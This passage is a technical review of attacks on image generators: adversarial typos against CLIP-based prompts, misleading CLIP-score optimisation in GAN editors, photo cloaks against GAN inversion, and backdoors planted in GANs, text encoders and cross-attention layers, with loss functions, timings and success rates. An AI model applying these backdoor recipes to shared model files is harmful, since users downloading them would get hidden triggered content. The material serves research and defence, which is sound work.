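These 2023 results describe early versions of Stable Diffusion and are now dated. Du and colleagues tried only some of their prompts on DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, and they gave example pictures as evidence.

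### A stronger search on an old model

*CAHS-Attack* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, November 2025) returns to the first goal with two searches. The first search alters three characters inside the prompt, and the second adds three more at the end. Both minimize the similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the original and altered prompts. The paper calls this a black-box attack because it needs no access to the denoising network, but it does need CLIP's text encoder, which is public.

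Despite its date, the experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the prompts came from Du and colleagues' two collections. Xia and colleagues also ran the older methods for comparison:

| Method | Embedding similarity, short | CLIP score, short | Embedding similarity, long | CLIP score, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.000 | 0.279 | 1.000 | 0.318 |
| Zhuang and colleagues, genetic search | 0.600 | 0.257 | 0.797 | 0.318 |
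| Du and colleagues | 0.522 | 0.269 | 0.781 | 0.331 |
| CAHS-Attack | 0.185 | 0.149 | 0.328 | 0.253 |

CAHS-Attack did the most damage. On short prompts, it also raised the FID from 18.5 to 118.9, so the pictures resembled the real photographs in the comparison set much less. More surprisingly, the two older methods left the CLIP scores of long prompts unchanged or slightly higher, which seems inconsistent with the 81.2% success rate that Du and colleagues reported. The measures differ, since a picture can fit most of a long description and still lack its main object. But the rerun may also have reproduced Du and colleagues' method poorly, because it gave an embedding similarity of 0.52 on short prompts, compared with 0.72 in the original paper.

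Further tests by Xia and colleagues show that, for short prompts, the changes inside the prompt cause most of the damage. The CLIP score was 0.163 with only those three changes, almost as low as with the full method, and 0.259 with only the three added characters. On long prompts, the added characters alone had no harmful effect (the score was 0.323). A long description gives the encoder many other clues to the subject, and characters added beyond CLIP's 75-token limit have no effect.

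Attackers have also used weaknesses in text encoders to get around prompt filters.

### Typing errors that people might make

People rarely end a prompt with five random symbols by accident. Gao and colleagues limited their search to three kinds of plausible error: typing slips such as swapped or missing letters, lookalike characters, and spellings that sound the same. They generated several pictures from both the original and the altered prompt, and looked for errors that made the two sets as different as possible. They needed only the pictures, not access to the inside of the model.

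The search ran on Stable Diffusion with four collections of 100 prompts each. On average, it used two to three typos or lookalike characters per prompt, or five to six character changes for sound-alike spellings. CLIP scores fell from between 0.25 and 0.29 to between 0.19 and 0.23. Three people also rated how well the pictures matched the original text, and an attack counted as successful if the rating dropped by more than one point. Success rates in the main test ranged from 76% to 86%. These rates are slightly inflated because they exclude prompts for which the altered version produced a clearly better picture.

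The errors were realistic in form, but software chose them. The search identified the most important words, then kept the most damaging of several random errors. At moderate error rates on one of the collections, the best versions of the search reduced the CLIP score more than twice as fast as random typing slips and lookalikes did. On another collection, random errors in every word did less harm than the search did.

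*ProTIP* (2024) distinguishes between whether any small change can break a prompt and how likely a random error is to do so. Most studies test the first, which is the right approach if there is an attacker, but the second matters more for ordinary users. Suppose one in 50 possible typos ruins a certain prompt. A thorough search will find that typo, and the prompt will be counted as broken, but a user who makes one random typo has a 2% chance of a bad picture. A high success rate in a search is therefore weak evidence of how often everyday typos spoil pictures. *ProTIP* estimates the probability for random errors with statistical guarantees and is, by its own account, the first framework to do so for text-to-image models.

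### Does the altered prompt still mean the same?

An adversarial prompt is evidence of a fault only if a person would still expect the original picture. Several of the published examples fail this test. When Du and colleagues added a ball to a prompt for a photo of a bat, a baseball bat replaced the animal. Most readers would have made the same switch. The nouns added to their other short prompts also change the request. If someone asks for a salmon and a feather, the picture should contain both, and leaving one out is a failure of composition.

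CAHS-Attack has a related problem with short words. Changing three characters can replace every letter of "cat", and then a person could not guess the animal either. Xia and colleagues did not ask people whether they could still understand the altered prompts.

Automatic measures don't establish whether an altered prompt keeps its meaning. Du and colleagues took high similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the original and altered prompts as a sign that the meaning had survived, while Xia and colleagues took low similarity in the same kind of embedding as a sign that the attack had worked. If typos distort CLIP's embeddings, the similarity score can't show whether a typo has changed the meaning for a person.

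Abad Rocamora and colleagues take more care to exclude edits that change a prompt's meaning. They left out attacks that replace whole words, partly because an earlier study of such attacks on language models found that 56.5% of them changed the meaning of the sentence. Changing a single character can also change the meaning. Without further rules, their search turned "bear" into "beer", "stop" into "shop" and "bananas" into "bandanas", and Stable Diffusion correctly drew what the new words meant. They therefore adopted a rule from a 2024 study by Chanakya, Harsha and Singh, which forbids changes that create a new English word. The rule relies on a dictionary, so it still allows changes that create abbreviations or rare words such as "smurf".

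### Training the encoder to ignore small changes

With this rule in place, Abad Rocamora and colleagues developed a defence called LEAF. It retrains CLIP's text encoder so that a caption with a typo gets nearly the same embedding as the correct caption. In simplified form, the training minimises

L = average of max ‖τ₀(x) − τ(x′)‖², over all x′ within *k* character changes of x

τ₀ is the original encoder, which stays fixed, and τ is the copy in training. The maximum means that training uses the most harmful change the software can find, and *k* was 1 in the final version. Struppek and colleagues' remedy for lookalike letters works in much the same way, but LEAF covers many more possible changes. Because the target is always the original encoder's embedding, a developer can put the new encoder into an existing image generator without retraining the rest.

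Searching thoroughly for the worst change in every caption would take too long. LEAF instead tries a fixed number of random positions, keeps the most sensitive one, and then tries random characters there. In a test on a smaller CLIP model, this took 3.2 seconds for 128 captions, while the fastest version of an older search took 15.2 seconds. The two methods produced almost equally robust encoders.

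The ban on new English words also matters in training. Without it, the encoder is trained to give "bear" and "beer" the same embedding, and the embeddings of different objects move closer together. Retraining the text encoder lowered CLIP's accuracy at recognising ImageNet pictures from 74.7% to 65.5% without the ban, but only to 72.6% with it.

The main test of robustness used AG-News, a collection of news texts in four categories. CLIP compares each text with one picture per category and picks the closest. *Adversarial accuracy* is the share of texts that it still classifies correctly after a search for the most harmful change. When the search could change one character, LEAF raised adversarial accuracy from 44.5% to 63.3% for a CLIP model whose image encoder had already undergone similar training. With the ordinary image encoder, LEAF raised it from 44.7% to 60.1%, while accuracy on unaltered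 texts fell from 74.4% to 73.9%. With either encoder, more than a third of the texts were still misclassified after the search.

For image generation, the team put the new encoders into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. They used captions from MS-COCO and searched for harmful changes with the same goal as Zhuang and colleagues. A different version of CLIP then scored each picture against the original caption:

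| Changed characters | SD 1.5, original encoder | SD 1.5, LEAF | SDXL, original encoders | SDXL, LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.315 | 0.310 | 0.319 | 0.318 |
| 1 | 0.275 | 0.280 | 0.283 | 0.294 |
| 2 | 0.230 | 0.252 | 0.247 | 0.271 |
| 3 | 0.195 | 0.226 | 0.215 | 0.247 |
| 4 | 0.174 | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.225 |

Changing two characters in a caption lowered the CLIP score about a third less with LEAF than with the original encoders, in both generators. LEAF made results for unaltered captions slightly worse, with the smaller drop in SDXL. In a set of five example captions with two changes each, SDXL with its original encoders drew something entirely different for two of them. With LEAF, all five pictures resembled the originals, although some details, such as the number of objects, were wrong.

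LEAF helped only slightly when a single character was changed. On a second collection of captions, Flickr30k, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored marginally lower with LEAF (0.304) than with the original encoder (0.307). This seems odd at first, because LEAF made the embeddings far more stable. On MS-COCO, the similarity between the embeddings before and after one change rose from 0.56 to 0.87.

One possible reason is that LEAF's training target is a single vector for the whole text, while Stable Diffusion uses all 77 vectors, so the others can still shift even if that one stays in place. Results from Gao and colleagues also suggest that a stable text embedding doesn't guarantee a stable picture. They compared errors chosen to mislead the text encoder with errors chosen to spoil the picture while keeping the text embedding close to the original. For the same shift in the embedding, the second kind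 damaged the picture more. This result needs some caution because their paper contradicts itself about which slope in the graph belongs to which attack.

Researchers at first expected typo correction to be enough to defend language models, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that their own earlier work easily broke such defences. Spelling checkers may still be useful for accidental errors.

### Encoders other than CLIP

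Almost all the pictures in these experiments came from models that use CLIP to encode the prompt. SDXL is the newest of these models. Abad Rocamora and colleagues retrained only CLIP encoders, so LEAF does not cover the T5 encoder in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX or the Llama encoder in HiDream-I1. T5 and Llama learned from text that was far more varied than image captions and may have included more misspellings. But they also split text into tokens, so an unfamiliar string could still lead to an unusual embedding. In a generator with several encoders, a correct embedding from one might partly make up for a bad one from another, but the experiments described here do not test that.

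They also provide little evidence about GANs. Chanakya and colleagues tested single-character changes on a GAN that uses CLIP to generate pictures from text, and found that changing one word into another led to a different object. Editors such as StyleCLIP instead change an existing picture. StyleCLIP's averaging over 80 sentence templates would probably not remove the effect of a typo, because the typo would appear in all 80.

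## What can go wrong inside a GAN-based editor?

A GAN-based editor can fail even when every letter of the prompt is correct. StyleCLIP's latent optimisation, for example, starts from a recovered latent code, uses a CLIP score to decide how to change it, and relies on a generator file to turn the final code into a picture. Text enters only through the CLIP score, so a misleading score is a weakness of the text control itself. A wrong starting code or a tampered generator would also cause failures in an editor controlled by sliders instead of a prompt.

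### A higher score without the requested change

Latent optimisation assumes that a picture with a higher CLIP score fits the prompt better. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *FuseDream*, describe two cases in which it didn't. Their system generates pictures from text by searching the latent codes of BigGAN, a GAN trained on the 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet. In its simplest form, the search looks for the code ξ that maximises

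CLIP(t, g(ξ))

Here *t* is the text, *g* is BigGAN, and CLIP stands for the CLIP score.

In the first case, Liu and colleagues took a photograph and, without using a GAN, changed its pixels very slightly to raise its score for a text. The result looked almost identical to the original but scored much higher. In the second case, they started from a BigGAN code that produced a dog and optimised it for a photo of a cat. The score rose, but the picture changed only slightly in colour and still showed a dog.

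Both cases are possible because CLIP's image encoder responds to faint patterns that mean nothing to a person. An optimiser makes whatever changes raise the score fastest, and these may add such a pattern instead of pointed ears and whiskers. *CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023) showed this by calculating how each pixel of a picture should change to fit a text better. With ordinary CLIP, the resulting maps bore no recognisable relation to the text.

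### Averaging over altered copies

Liu and colleagues' remedy, AugCLIP, scores many randomly altered copies of the picture and takes the average:

AugCLIP(t, v) = average of CLIP(t, v′), over random alterations v′ of the picture v

The alterations shift the picture, resize it, change its colours or blank out a patch. A real cat is still recognisable after any of these, and CLIP's training pictures already varied in such ways, so its score should barely drop. A faint pattern usually depends on exact pixel values and positions. To raise the average score, it would have to work on most of the altered copies at once, which is much harder.

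Suppose the dog picture has a score of 0.20 for "cat" (these numbers are made up). A faint pattern raises the score to 0.35 on the picture itself but only to 0.21 on a typical altered copy. Turning the dog into a cat gives 0.30 on the picture and on nearly all the copies. The pattern therefore scores higher on the picture itself, but the cat scores higher when the score is averaged over the copies.

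In Liu and colleagues' example, maximising AugCLIP quickly turned the dog into a white cat. The plain CLIP score rose about as much as when they optimised it directly, so the averaging did little to reduce that gain. But these are single illustrated examples, which don't show how often the plain score misleads an optimiser.

A caption-matching test in the same paper provides some broader evidence. A system generated a picture for each of 30,000 captions, and a model then had to pick the right caption from 100 candidates. Liu and colleagues ran the test once with CLIP and once with an unrelated matching model. BigSleep, an earlier program, also steers BigGAN by CLIP score.

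| Pictures | Right caption according to CLIP | Right caption according to the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.8% | 68.6% |
| BigSleep | 91.9% | 28.8% |
| FuseDream | 96.4% | 65.6% |

BigSleep's pictures get higher CLIP scores for fitting their captions than real photographs do, but the other model could match fewer than a third of them to their captions. This gap would be expected if part of the CLIP score came from patterns that only CLIP responds to, although BigSleep's pictures are also often unclear, and the other model may have handled their style poorly. FuseDream did almost as well as real photographs with the other model, but it also improved the search in other ways, so its results can't all be attributed to AugCLIP. FuseDream's pictures still beat real photographs by 14 percentage points when scored with CLIP, so even with AugCLIP's averaging, a CLIP score remains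 a poor way to evaluate a system that has optimised CLIP.

Ganz and Elad changed the scorer instead. They fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on pictures with small harmful perturbations and left the text encoder unchanged, whereas LEAF retrains only the text encoder. The new encoder's pixel maps were visibly related to the text. They then used it in CLIPDraw, a program that draws with curves by raising the CLIP score. Without altered copies, ordinary CLIP produced nothing meaningful, while the fine-tuned version produced drawings that matched the text much better. The fine-tuned encoder also improved the results when CLIPDraw used altered copies, so the two remedies can be combined.

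### Does this happen in StyleCLIP?

FuseDream generates new pictures with BigGAN, so its experiments don't directly show what can go wrong when StyleCLIP edits existing ones with StyleGAN. But both methods work mainly by adjusting a latent code to raise a CLIP score. *Towards Counterfactual Image Manipulation via CLIP* (2022) says this makes StyleCLIP susceptible to adversarial solutions, and that it can also get stuck. This is a judgement about StyleCLIP's objective rather than a count of failed edits.

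StyleCLIP's loss also includes two terms that keep the new code close to the old one and preserve the person's identity. They should help against one kind of failure, in which the optimiser wanders off to a strange code whose picture no longer looks like a face. They offer no obvious protection against the failure in the dog example, where the picture stayed too close to its starting point. They could even make it more likely, as these made-up values for the prompt "a beard" show:

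| Result | CLIP distance | Penalty for moving the code | Identity penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting face | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Face with a beard | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| Same face with a faint pattern | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.73 |

The beard and the pattern improve the CLIP term equally, but the beard needs a larger step and makes the face harder to recognise, so the pattern has the lower total loss. Lowering the weights on these two penalties would reduce the pattern's advantage but allow more unwanted changes. This may partly explain why Patashnik and colleagues found latent optimisation so sensitive to its settings.

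The generator determines whether such a pattern is available. In the photograph experiment, the software could change every pixel independently. A StyleGAN editor can only produce pictures that its generator can draw, which rules out many patterns. Ganz and Elad accordingly list searching a generator's latent space among the usual workarounds for CLIP's poor guidance. But a generator doesn't remove the problem, since the search in the dog example also took place among latent codes. Still, StyleCLIP's optimiser often does find the requested change, as Patashnik and colleagues' many visible edits show. A misleading pattern seems most likely when the prompt describes something the GAN draws badly or not at all, because such a pattern may then be the only way left to raise the score.

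StyleCLIP's three methods probably differ in how exposed they are to CLIP's errors. Latent optimisation runs a new search for every picture and can exploit CLIP's quirks near that picture. The mapper trains on the same kind of loss, but its network has to work for many faces, so a pattern that depends on one face's exact pixels helps little. Global directions don't search for a higher score, so they are open to CLIP's general errors but not to a pattern tailored to one picture.

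An editor could adopt AugCLIP without changing anything else, since the published StyleCLIP loss scores each picture once, with no altered copies. FuseDream's other main improvement is harder to use in an editor because it scores 10,000 random codes and starts from a combination of the best few, whereas an editor has to start from the user's photograph.

Another option is to compare changes instead of end results. StyleGAN-NADA favors edits that move the picture through CLIP's space in the same direction as the text, such as from "face" to "face with a beard". According to *Towards Counterfactual Image Manipulation via CLIP*, this avoids adversarial solutions. The paper's own editor adds a loss that contrasts the desired result with unwanted ones.

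*Geometry Preserving Loss Functions Promote Improved Adaptation of Blackbox Generative Model* (2026) still follows StyleCLIP's basic method in its text-editing experiment, with a frozen generator, a CLIP loss and a small penalty for changing the latent code. A user of such an editor should check the picture before trusting a rising CLIP score.

### A photograph that leads to the wrong code

The owner of a photograph can interfere with GAN inversion, the step that gives the editor its starting code. *UnGANable* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2022) does this by adding a protective perturbation, called a cloak, to the photograph. The cloaked photograph should look the same to people but lead the software to a code for a different face. The method targets inversion because whoever does the editing fully controls every later step.

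They considered two ways of recovering the code. The first starts from random numbers and adjusts them until the generator reproduces the photograph. The second, called hybrid inversion, uses a trained encoder to estimate a good starting code and then adjusts it in the same way. When the defender knows which generator the editor uses, the cloak for the first method maximises

κ · D(E(x̂), I(x)) + (1 − κ) · D(F(x̂), F(x))

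subject to a limit on how much any pixel may change. Here *x* is the original photograph, x̂ is the cloaked one, and D measures how different two vectors are. I(x) is the code recovered from the original, and E is an encoder that the defender trains to estimate the code of the cloaked version quickly. F is a public image-recognition network. The first part pushes the latent code away from the correct one, and the second changes the features that a recognition network extracts. The factor κ balances the two.

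For hybrid inversion, Li and colleagues found that a search starting from a code of all zeros made almost no progress, so this cloak has a more specific target and pushes the encoder's estimate towards zero.

A person who posts a portrait online doesn't know who might edit it or with what software, so Li and colleagues designed black-box cloaks, which use only the recognition network. In all, they tested five cloaks with different assumptions about the defender's knowledge, on four GANs trained on faces, including StyleGAN and StyleGAN2. For each GAN, they used 500 generated faces that it could normally reconstruct. The *matching rate* is the share of reconstructions that a face recognition program judged to still show the same person. A low rate means good protection.

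With the cloak that assumes knowledge of the generator, the matching rate on StyleGAN2 fell from 86% at the smallest permitted pixel change to 16% at the largest. But some of the larger changes were visible. The results for real photographs are more relevant to an ordinary user. They cover 200 portraits and only the black-box cloaks, and the rates below are for the same moderate limit on pixel changes:

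| Inversion method | Matching rate, generated faces | Matching rate, real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| From random numbers | 47.4% | 7.2% |
| Hybrid | 60.6% | 19.1% |

Li and colleagues describe the changes at this limit as imperceptible, and the structural similarity between the cloaked and original photographs was 0.94 out of 1. The protection worked much better on real photographs than on generated faces, which are easier to invert because the GAN can reproduce them exactly. The 200 portraits were the ones StyleGAN2 reconstructed best from a large collection, so the low matching rates aren't simply due to photographs that would have failed to match even without cloaking.

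The cloaks also did better than 13 ordinary distortions, such as blur and added noise, when both degraded the picture equally. Li and colleagues then tried four countermeasures an editor might use. Two raised the matching rate slightly, and two lowered it further. However, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) report in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need …* that they removed UnGANable's protection from most of the pictures they tested.

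It is uncertain how well the cloaks would work against StyleCLIP. All the experiments recovered *z*, the random numbers from which each generator starts, but StyleCLIP uses e4e to estimate a W+ code, which enters StyleGAN at a later stage. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their work doesn't cover such later-stage codes, which they say allow better inversion. A black-box cloak doesn't depend on a particular encoder, so it might disturb e4e too, but their results don't show whether it does. The cloaks also aren't designed for editors that transform a photograph without recovering a code.

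If a cloak did mislead e4e, StyleCLIP would apply the prompt to the wrong face. Its identity term would not correct the error. That term compares the edited face with the reconstruction, not with the original photograph, so it would preserve the wrong person's features.

### A generator with a hidden picture

The generator could contain a backdoor if someone else trained it. According to *The Devil is in the GAN* (Rawat, Levacher and Sinn, 2021), training StyleGAN takes more than 41 days on one data-centre GPU, so many users will download a finished model instead.

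Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020), in *BAAAN*, built such a backdoor by training a GAN with two discriminators. The trigger was an unusual value in the noise vector from which the generator starts. One discriminator judged the pictures from ordinary noise, and the other judged the pictures from noise with the trigger. Training the generator maximised the average of

½ log D(G(z)) + ½ log D_b(G(z_b))

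D and D_b are the two discriminators, z is ordinary noise, and z_b is noise with the trigger. The first half rewards the generator for pictures that look like the normal training data, and the second half for pictures that look like a collection chosen by the attacker. With equal weights, the generator has to learn to make both kinds of picture.

Salem and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, small photographs of objects, and faces. The quality of the normal pictures barely changed. Compared with a clean GAN, FID was 0.8% worse for digits and between 1% and 2.2% better for the other two. The hidden collections were mild, each only a part of what the GAN already drew, such as the digits 0 to 4 or only women's faces. Such biased output could do harm if a company used the GAN to produce training data, but it is easier to hide than a completely unrelated picture.

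Rawat and colleagues set the harder goal of hiding a picture unlike anything in the training data. They also wrote the two aims as separate terms:

L = L_stealth + λ · L_fidelity

L_stealth = average of ‖G*(z) − G(z)‖², over ordinary inputs z

L_fidelity = ‖G*(z_trigger) − x_target‖²

G is the original generator and G* is the altered one. The stealth term penalises any difference between their normal pictures. The fidelity term penalises any difference between the hidden picture *x_target* and what G* produces from the trigger. λ sets the balance between the two terms. This version of the stealth term needs only a trained generator, not the original training data.

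They tried it in two forms. One retrains the existing numbers in the generator, and the other freezes them and trains additional units alongside. A third method trains a generator from scratch, with the ordinary GAN loss as its stealth term. The hidden picture was an icon of a devil's face. These are the results for a GAN trained on small photographs of objects, with BAAAN for comparison:

| Generator | Error in the hidden picture | FID of normal pictures | Distance from the icon to the closest of a million random pictures |
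|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 51.4 | 1,078 |
| BAAAN | 1.02 | 54.3 | 337 |
| New method, trained from scratch | 2.26 | 53.6 | 857 |
| Existing generator, retrained | 0.003 | 51.5 | 1,069 |
| Existing generator, expanded | 0.003 | 51.6 | 1,078 |

The errors and distances are sums of squared pixel differences. The two methods that start from a trained generator reproduced the icon almost perfectly and left the normal pictures nearly unchanged. They also need the least computation, which increases the risk for anyone who downloads models.

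None of the million random pictures resembled the icon, even for the generators whose closest picture was somewhat nearer to it. Random testing is unlikely to find the trigger because it occupies a tiny part of a huge space. Rawat and colleagues give the example of an input of 128 random numbers, where even a hidden picture that appeared whenever all 128 were positive would turn up only once in 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

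A directed search did better. It started from random inputs and adjusted them to bring the output as close as possible to the icon. This recovered the icon from every altered generator in the table except the expanded one, but it requires the defender to know or guess what the hidden picture looks like.

To test a large model, Rawat and colleagues hid a stop sign in StyleGAN. First, they looked for 18 vectors that would make the unaltered main network draw the sign. Then they replaced the step that copies *w* to all 18 layers with a layer trained to output the stop-sign vectors for the trigger and the usual copies of *w* for everything else. The work took less than a day on one GPU. The extra layer made the model about 18% larger, and the pixel values of normal faces changed by just over 2% on average. The stop sign had some visible flaws but was easy to recognise.

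### Could a prompt set off the trigger?

In both studies, the trigger is part of the generator's random input, so an attacker has to supply or predict that input to use it. Rawat and colleagues point out that a supplier could distribute sample code that fixes the sequence of random numbers, and they advise users to secure how these numbers are generated. They also argue that a company could suffer even if no one uses the trigger, just because its model is found to contain an offensive or illegal picture.

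Someone who can only type a prompt into StyleCLIP is in a much weaker position. To edit a photograph, StyleCLIP gets its code from e4e and passes the 18 vectors straight to StyleGAN's main network, without using the random input *z* or the layer that Rawat and colleagues replaced. An edit should therefore bypass their backdoor, though they did not test this. The stop sign is also not a new danger for such an editor, because the unaltered main network could already draw it from the right 18 vectors. A search in W+ could in principle reach it in a clean copy of StyleGAN too.

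That reasoning depends on where the alteration is. A supplier who changed the main network could affect every edit. Systems like FuseDream also differ because they search the generator's random input directly. A prompt describing the hidden picture might then lead the search towards the trigger, much as the icon guided the directed search. The prompt would be a poorer guide than the icon, since a description fits many pictures. Rawat and colleagues also found that the output switched abruptly from normal to hidden close to the trigger, so the search would get little indication that the trigger was nearby.

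In GigaGAN, the prompt's vector is combined with the random numbers at the start and helps determine *w*. A supplier could try to tie the hidden picture to that vector instead of the random numbers, so that anyone who typed the right words could generate it. Neither study tested a generator that takes text.

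## Can a model file carry a hidden trigger?

Yes, and because a diffusion model takes a text prompt for every picture, a supplier can tie hidden behaviour to a word, a symbol or a single letter in the prompt. The backdoored GANs described above reacted instead to particular random numbers, which users never type. Researchers have built text triggers into text encoders, denoising networks and small add-on files. In many of their tests, more than 90% of the triggered pictures showed the hidden content, while ordinary prompts worked almost as before.

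### Why the text encoder is exposed

Training an encoder like CLIP takes hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, so nearly everyone uses one that is already trained. Because the encoder is a separate file, users can replace it, for example with one that handles another language. *TWIST* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 114,700 downloads of the most popular text encoder on Civitai, a site where people share image models and add-ons.

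Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, point out that most applications use a downloaded encoder without training it further, so a backdoor in the encoder doesn't have to survive later training. The altered encoder still produces the usual 77 vectors, so it works with the rest of the system without adjustment. It can also affect other programs. When Struppek and colleagues put an altered encoder into an image search tool, prompts with a trigger returned pictures that matched the hidden description.

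### Rickrolling the Artist

The paper takes its name from an internet joke in which a link unexpectedly leads to a Rick Astley music video. Struppek and colleagues started with two identical copies of CLIP's text encoder. They left one unchanged as a reference and trained the other to minimise

L = L_clean + β · L_trigger

L_clean = average difference between τ*(x) and τ(x)

L_trigger = average difference between τ*(x with trigger) and τ(y)

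τ is the original encoder, τ* is the copy in training, *x* is an ordinary prompt and *y* is the attacker's hidden description. L_clean keeps ordinary prompts unchanged. L_trigger gives any prompt that contains the trigger the embedding of the hidden description, and β sets the balance between the two. The training needs only a collection of English sentences, with no pictures and no access to CLIP's original training data. The remedy for lookalike letters described earlier uses almost the same method for the opposite purpose.

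The denoising network needs no changes, because the altered encoder gives it an embedding that it can already draw. If a user asks for a boat on a lake and the prompt contains the trigger, the network may receive the embedding for a portrait of a singer and correctly draw the singer. The attack can therefore produce only images that the generator is already able to draw, and it can't force the generator to reproduce one exact picture.

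Struppek and colleagues tested backdoors that replaced the whole scene and others that kept the scene but added an attribute, such as a black-and-white style. The triggers included lookalike letters, emojis and ordinary words. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, adding one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a data-centre GPU. Even with 32 backdoors in the encoder, the model reliably drew the hidden scenes, and the encoder's accuracy at recognising ordinary pictures fell only slightly.

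The attack sometimes left parts of the requested scene in the picture, and some prompts needed more than one altered letter. It also sometimes failed to change attributes of people with a very distinctive appearance, such as celebrities. Struppek and colleagues didn't give a success rate because they thought it described an image generator's behaviour poorly. Later teams repeated the attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured success rates between 90% and 99%.

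The same training can also be used for protection. Struppek and colleagues made words connected with nudity act as triggers for an empty description, which in effect removed their meaning. But prompts that imply nudity without naming it, such as one describing a person taking a shower, could still produce nude images.

These results are from 2022 and concern a model with a single text encoder. Newer generators often have two or more, and a clean encoder might compensate for an altered one.

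### Do several encoders protect each other?

Chen, Jeong and colleagues tested this in 2026 on Stable Diffusion 3, whose text encoders are CLIP-L, CLIP-G and T5-XXL. They trained a backdoor into each encoder separately, using the two goals from *Rickrolling the Artist*. They then generated pictures with every combination of backdoored and clean encoders to find the smallest backdoored set that worked as well as backdooring all three.

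They also repeated the attack with low-rank adapters, which store a change to a model in a small file. An adapter leaves a large matrix W as it is and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

W′ = W + B · A

A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 numbers. An adapter made of a 768 × 4 matrix B and a 4 × 768 matrix A has only 6,144, about 1% as many. A method called MELT combines these adapters with the smallest effective set of encoders.

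| What the backdoor changes | Encoders that had to be altered | Success with full training | Success with adapters | Numbers in the adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | CLIP-G | 100% | 99% | 6.3 million |
| The style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 100% | 100% | 8.1 million |
| An action | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% | 77% | 8.1 million |
| The whole scene | All three | 98% | 99% | 11.4 million |

Having several encoders gave some protection against the most drastic change. The hidden scene appeared in 70% of pictures when only the two CLIP encoders were altered, and in about 98% when T5 was altered as well. Altering one encoder was enough to replace a single object, so the other encoders gave no protection against that.

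The object test may have been easier to pass than it looks. The trigger was a lookalike letter inside the word for the object, so the two clean encoders received a damaged word. They may have given the image generator only a weak signal for the original object, which CLIP-G could override. A trigger elsewhere in the prompt would have left that word intact and might have made the override harder.

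Actions were the hardest to change. Altering all three encoders gave the same 76% as altering two, so T5 was not preventing the change. Chen, Jeong and colleagues suggest that an action also depends on how the diffusion model arranges the people and objects. That seems plausible, since the generators discussed earlier often put things in the wrong place.

The adapters had at most about 0.2% as many parameters as the three encoders combined, which have 5.6 billion, so an attacker without the resources to retrain a large encoder can still plant a backdoor in it. The adapters had little effect on normal pictures, with an FID of 24.5 for the clean model and between 24.3 and 25.0 with the adapters.

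Small differences in these success rates mean little. The tests for styles and whole scenes used only 50 captions, so a single picture changes the rate for a given target by two percentage points. The difference between 70% and 98% is probably real, but the one between 98% and 99% could be chance. Software judged all the results. For styles and objects, the team trained CLIP-based classifiers. For scenes and actions, they asked a vision-language model a yes-or-no question about each picture. When asked whether a picture shows a cat on a table, the model may answer yes even if much of the original scene is still there.

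### Changing the encoder without training

TWIST, the method by Li and colleagues, changes a single layer in the middle of the text encoder. It is based on research on language models, where some middle layers appear to work like a lookup table that links a subject to facts about it. A small change to such a layer can link one subject to the facts about another.

The layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix W. TWIST adds a matrix made from two vectors, *u* and *v*, which changes the output to

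W x + (v · x) u

The vector *v* determines which inputs the change affects, and *u* determines how their outputs move. Suppose that *v* is (1, 0) and the trigger word reaches the layer as (1, 0). Its dot product with *v* is 1, so the output moves by *u*. A word that arrives as (0, 1) has a dot product of 0, so its output stays the same. But the output for a related word that arrives as (0.3, 0.95) moves by 0.3 *u*. The software searches for a *u* that brings the trigger's final embedding close to the target's, while penalizing changes larger than necessary.

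Inserting the backdoor took 25 seconds and no training data. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average success rate over five targets was 91%, and FID rose from 23.8 to 24.2. To measure success, Li and colleagues generated 500 pictures for each target and scored them with an image classifier. With five backdoors in one encoder, each with its own trigger, the average was still 91.6%.

They also edited the T5 encoder in FLUX.1 so that the word "dog" produced a cat. This worked in 95% of pictures, even though FLUX's clean CLIP encoder received the correctly spelled word. In the object test on Stable Diffusion 3, the trigger damaged the word, so the FLUX result is stronger evidence that one altered encoder can override another. But CLIP has only a small role in FLUX, so the result doesn't show that T5 would override CLIP in every design. Image quality also fell more than in Stable Diffusion, with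 FID rising from 29.5 to 32.8.

The backdoor can survive some of the changes users make. Li and colleagues downloaded ten low-rank adapters from Civitai and used them with the altered encoder. The backdoor's success rate averaged 88% with the five adapters unrelated to the trigger's subject and 64% with the five on the same subject, one of which disabled the backdoor completely. Users can't rely on such adapters as a defence, because they don't know which subject the backdoor concerns.

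### Changing how the denoising network reads the text

A supplier can also leave the text encoder alone and alter the denoising network. EvilEdit, a 2024 method, changes the matrices that turn text vectors into keys and values in the cross-attention layers. As *REDEditing* (2025) explains, it looks for new matrices that treat the trigger as the old ones treated the target, while changing as little as possible. For each matrix W, this means minimising

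‖W′ c_trigger − W c_target‖² + ‖W′ − W‖²

W′ is the new matrix, and c_trigger and c_target are the text vectors of the trigger and the target. In the earlier attention example, the edit would give the word "dog" the key and value of another word. The equation has an exact solution, so the edit takes about a second. A user who compared the text encoder with the original would find no difference.

It is unclear how well EvilEdit works. Li and colleagues measured an average success rate of 12.75% on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On the same model, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When LoRA Betrays*, measured 98.3%, and Chen, Jeong and colleagues measured 100%. Each team compared EvilEdit with its own attack, chose its own triggers and targets, and used a different judge. Li and colleagues suspect that EvilEdit's calculation is unstable and doesn't carry over well from one target to another. If so,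 a high rate on a few targets may not hold for others. For someone deciding whether to trust a file, the high figures matter more, because an attacker can try several targets and publish only a version that works.

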